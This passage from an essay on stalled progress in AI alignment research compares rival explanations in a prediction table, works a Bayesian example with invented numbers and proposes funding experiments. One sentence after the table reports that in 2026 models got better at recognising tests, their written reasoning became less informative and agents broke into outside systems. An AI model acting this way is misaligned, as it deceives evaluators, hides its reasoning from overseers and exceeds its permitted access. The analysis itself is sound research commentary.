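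### What each explanation predicts

This table compares the explanations by what they predict. Most of the predictions aren't stated in the sources, but they follow fairly naturally from each view. "Progress" here means progress on supervising systems whose work people can't judge.

| Explanation | Funding doubles | Outside proposals get a fair trial | Researchers leave the laboratories | Models grow more capable |
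|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic closure | More of the same work | Some succeed where accepted methods fail | Little change, as they take their filters with them | Accepted methods fail, and the field still overlooks alternatives |
| Streetlight effect | More easy work, little progress | Few succeed, unless they tackle hard problems | Little change while funders still want quick results | Current methods stop working |
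| Median researcher | Little progress, unless recruits are better | Good ones win but don't spread | Little change | The field is slow to notice subtle flaws |
| Concentration in laboratories | Helps if the money goes to independent groups | Some succeed by testing what companies avoid | More critical findings | Commercial pressure increases |
| Small, young field | Clear progress | A few succeed | Slower progress, for lack of access | Progress depends on whether the field keeps up |
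| No general guarantee is possible | Better systems, but no guarantee | None offers a guarantee | No change | Rare failures matter more |
| No stall | Somewhat faster progress | Few beat existing methods | Slower progress | Developers adapt their methods each time |

Only the last column has been tested much. During 2025, audit scores improved as models became more capable, which is what people who see no stall would expect. In 2026, models became better at recognising tests, their written reasoning became less informative, and agents broke into outside systems. These developments are closer to what the other views predict, but they do little to show which of them is right.

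Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a 25% chance to each of four mutually exclusive possibilities: closure, the streetlight effect, the lack of a general guarantee, and no stall. Suppose also that the bad news of 2026 had an 80% chance of occurring under each of the first three and a 40% chance if there was no stall. After the news, the observer should put the chance of no stall at about 14% and each of the others at about 29%. The news makes a stall more likely but doesn't favour closure over the other two explanations.

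Funding and attention have increased while progress on the hardest problem has remained slow, which is some evidence against the view that the field was simply too small to make faster progress. But this is only a partial test, because researchers need time to produce results and nobody knows how slow progress would have been without the growth.

Automated researchers are another way to add labour to the field, and their results so far fit the streetlight effect. They did well when they had a benchmark score to improve and badly on open-ended questions. Using them could shift the field further towards problems it can already measure. It could also free people to work on problems that are harder to measure, as Leike hopes.

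No one has properly tested the remaining two columns. Anthropic compared automated methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but these researchers were not really outsiders. The resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent for anyone to judge what difference leaving makes.

Several explanations can be true at once. A problem that offers no early results will drive people towards easier ones, so the difficulty of alignment strengthens the streetlight effect. Companies that want quick results strengthen it too, and a typical researcher may then mistake those results for progress on the main problem. The lack of a general guarantee is also compatible with Leike's optimism, because he wants a model that people have good reason to trust with alignment research, which requires much less than a proof that it will never fail.

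Other combinations of these explanations don't work. If alignment were impossible, neither Wentworth's physicists nor Williams's network could achieve it, and a larger field would only discover this sooner. Closure and the streetlight effect can affect different people, but they explain the same decision differently. In Williams's account, a researcher dismisses a good idea because she can't understand it, while in Wentworth's she understands the hard problem well enough to see that she has nowhere to start.

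Funders could test that difference and the effect of their own demands. They could pick proposals on hard problems by lottery, giving some researchers five years of support without requiring interim results and others ordinary one-year grants. If Wentworth is right, far more researchers with long grants than with short ones should still be working on their original problem after three years. If many stay but none makes progress, the difficulty of the problem becomes a better explanation than the field's incentives. To test closure, funders could include some outside proposals that reviewers had rejected as hard to follow, and see whether these do better than the rest.
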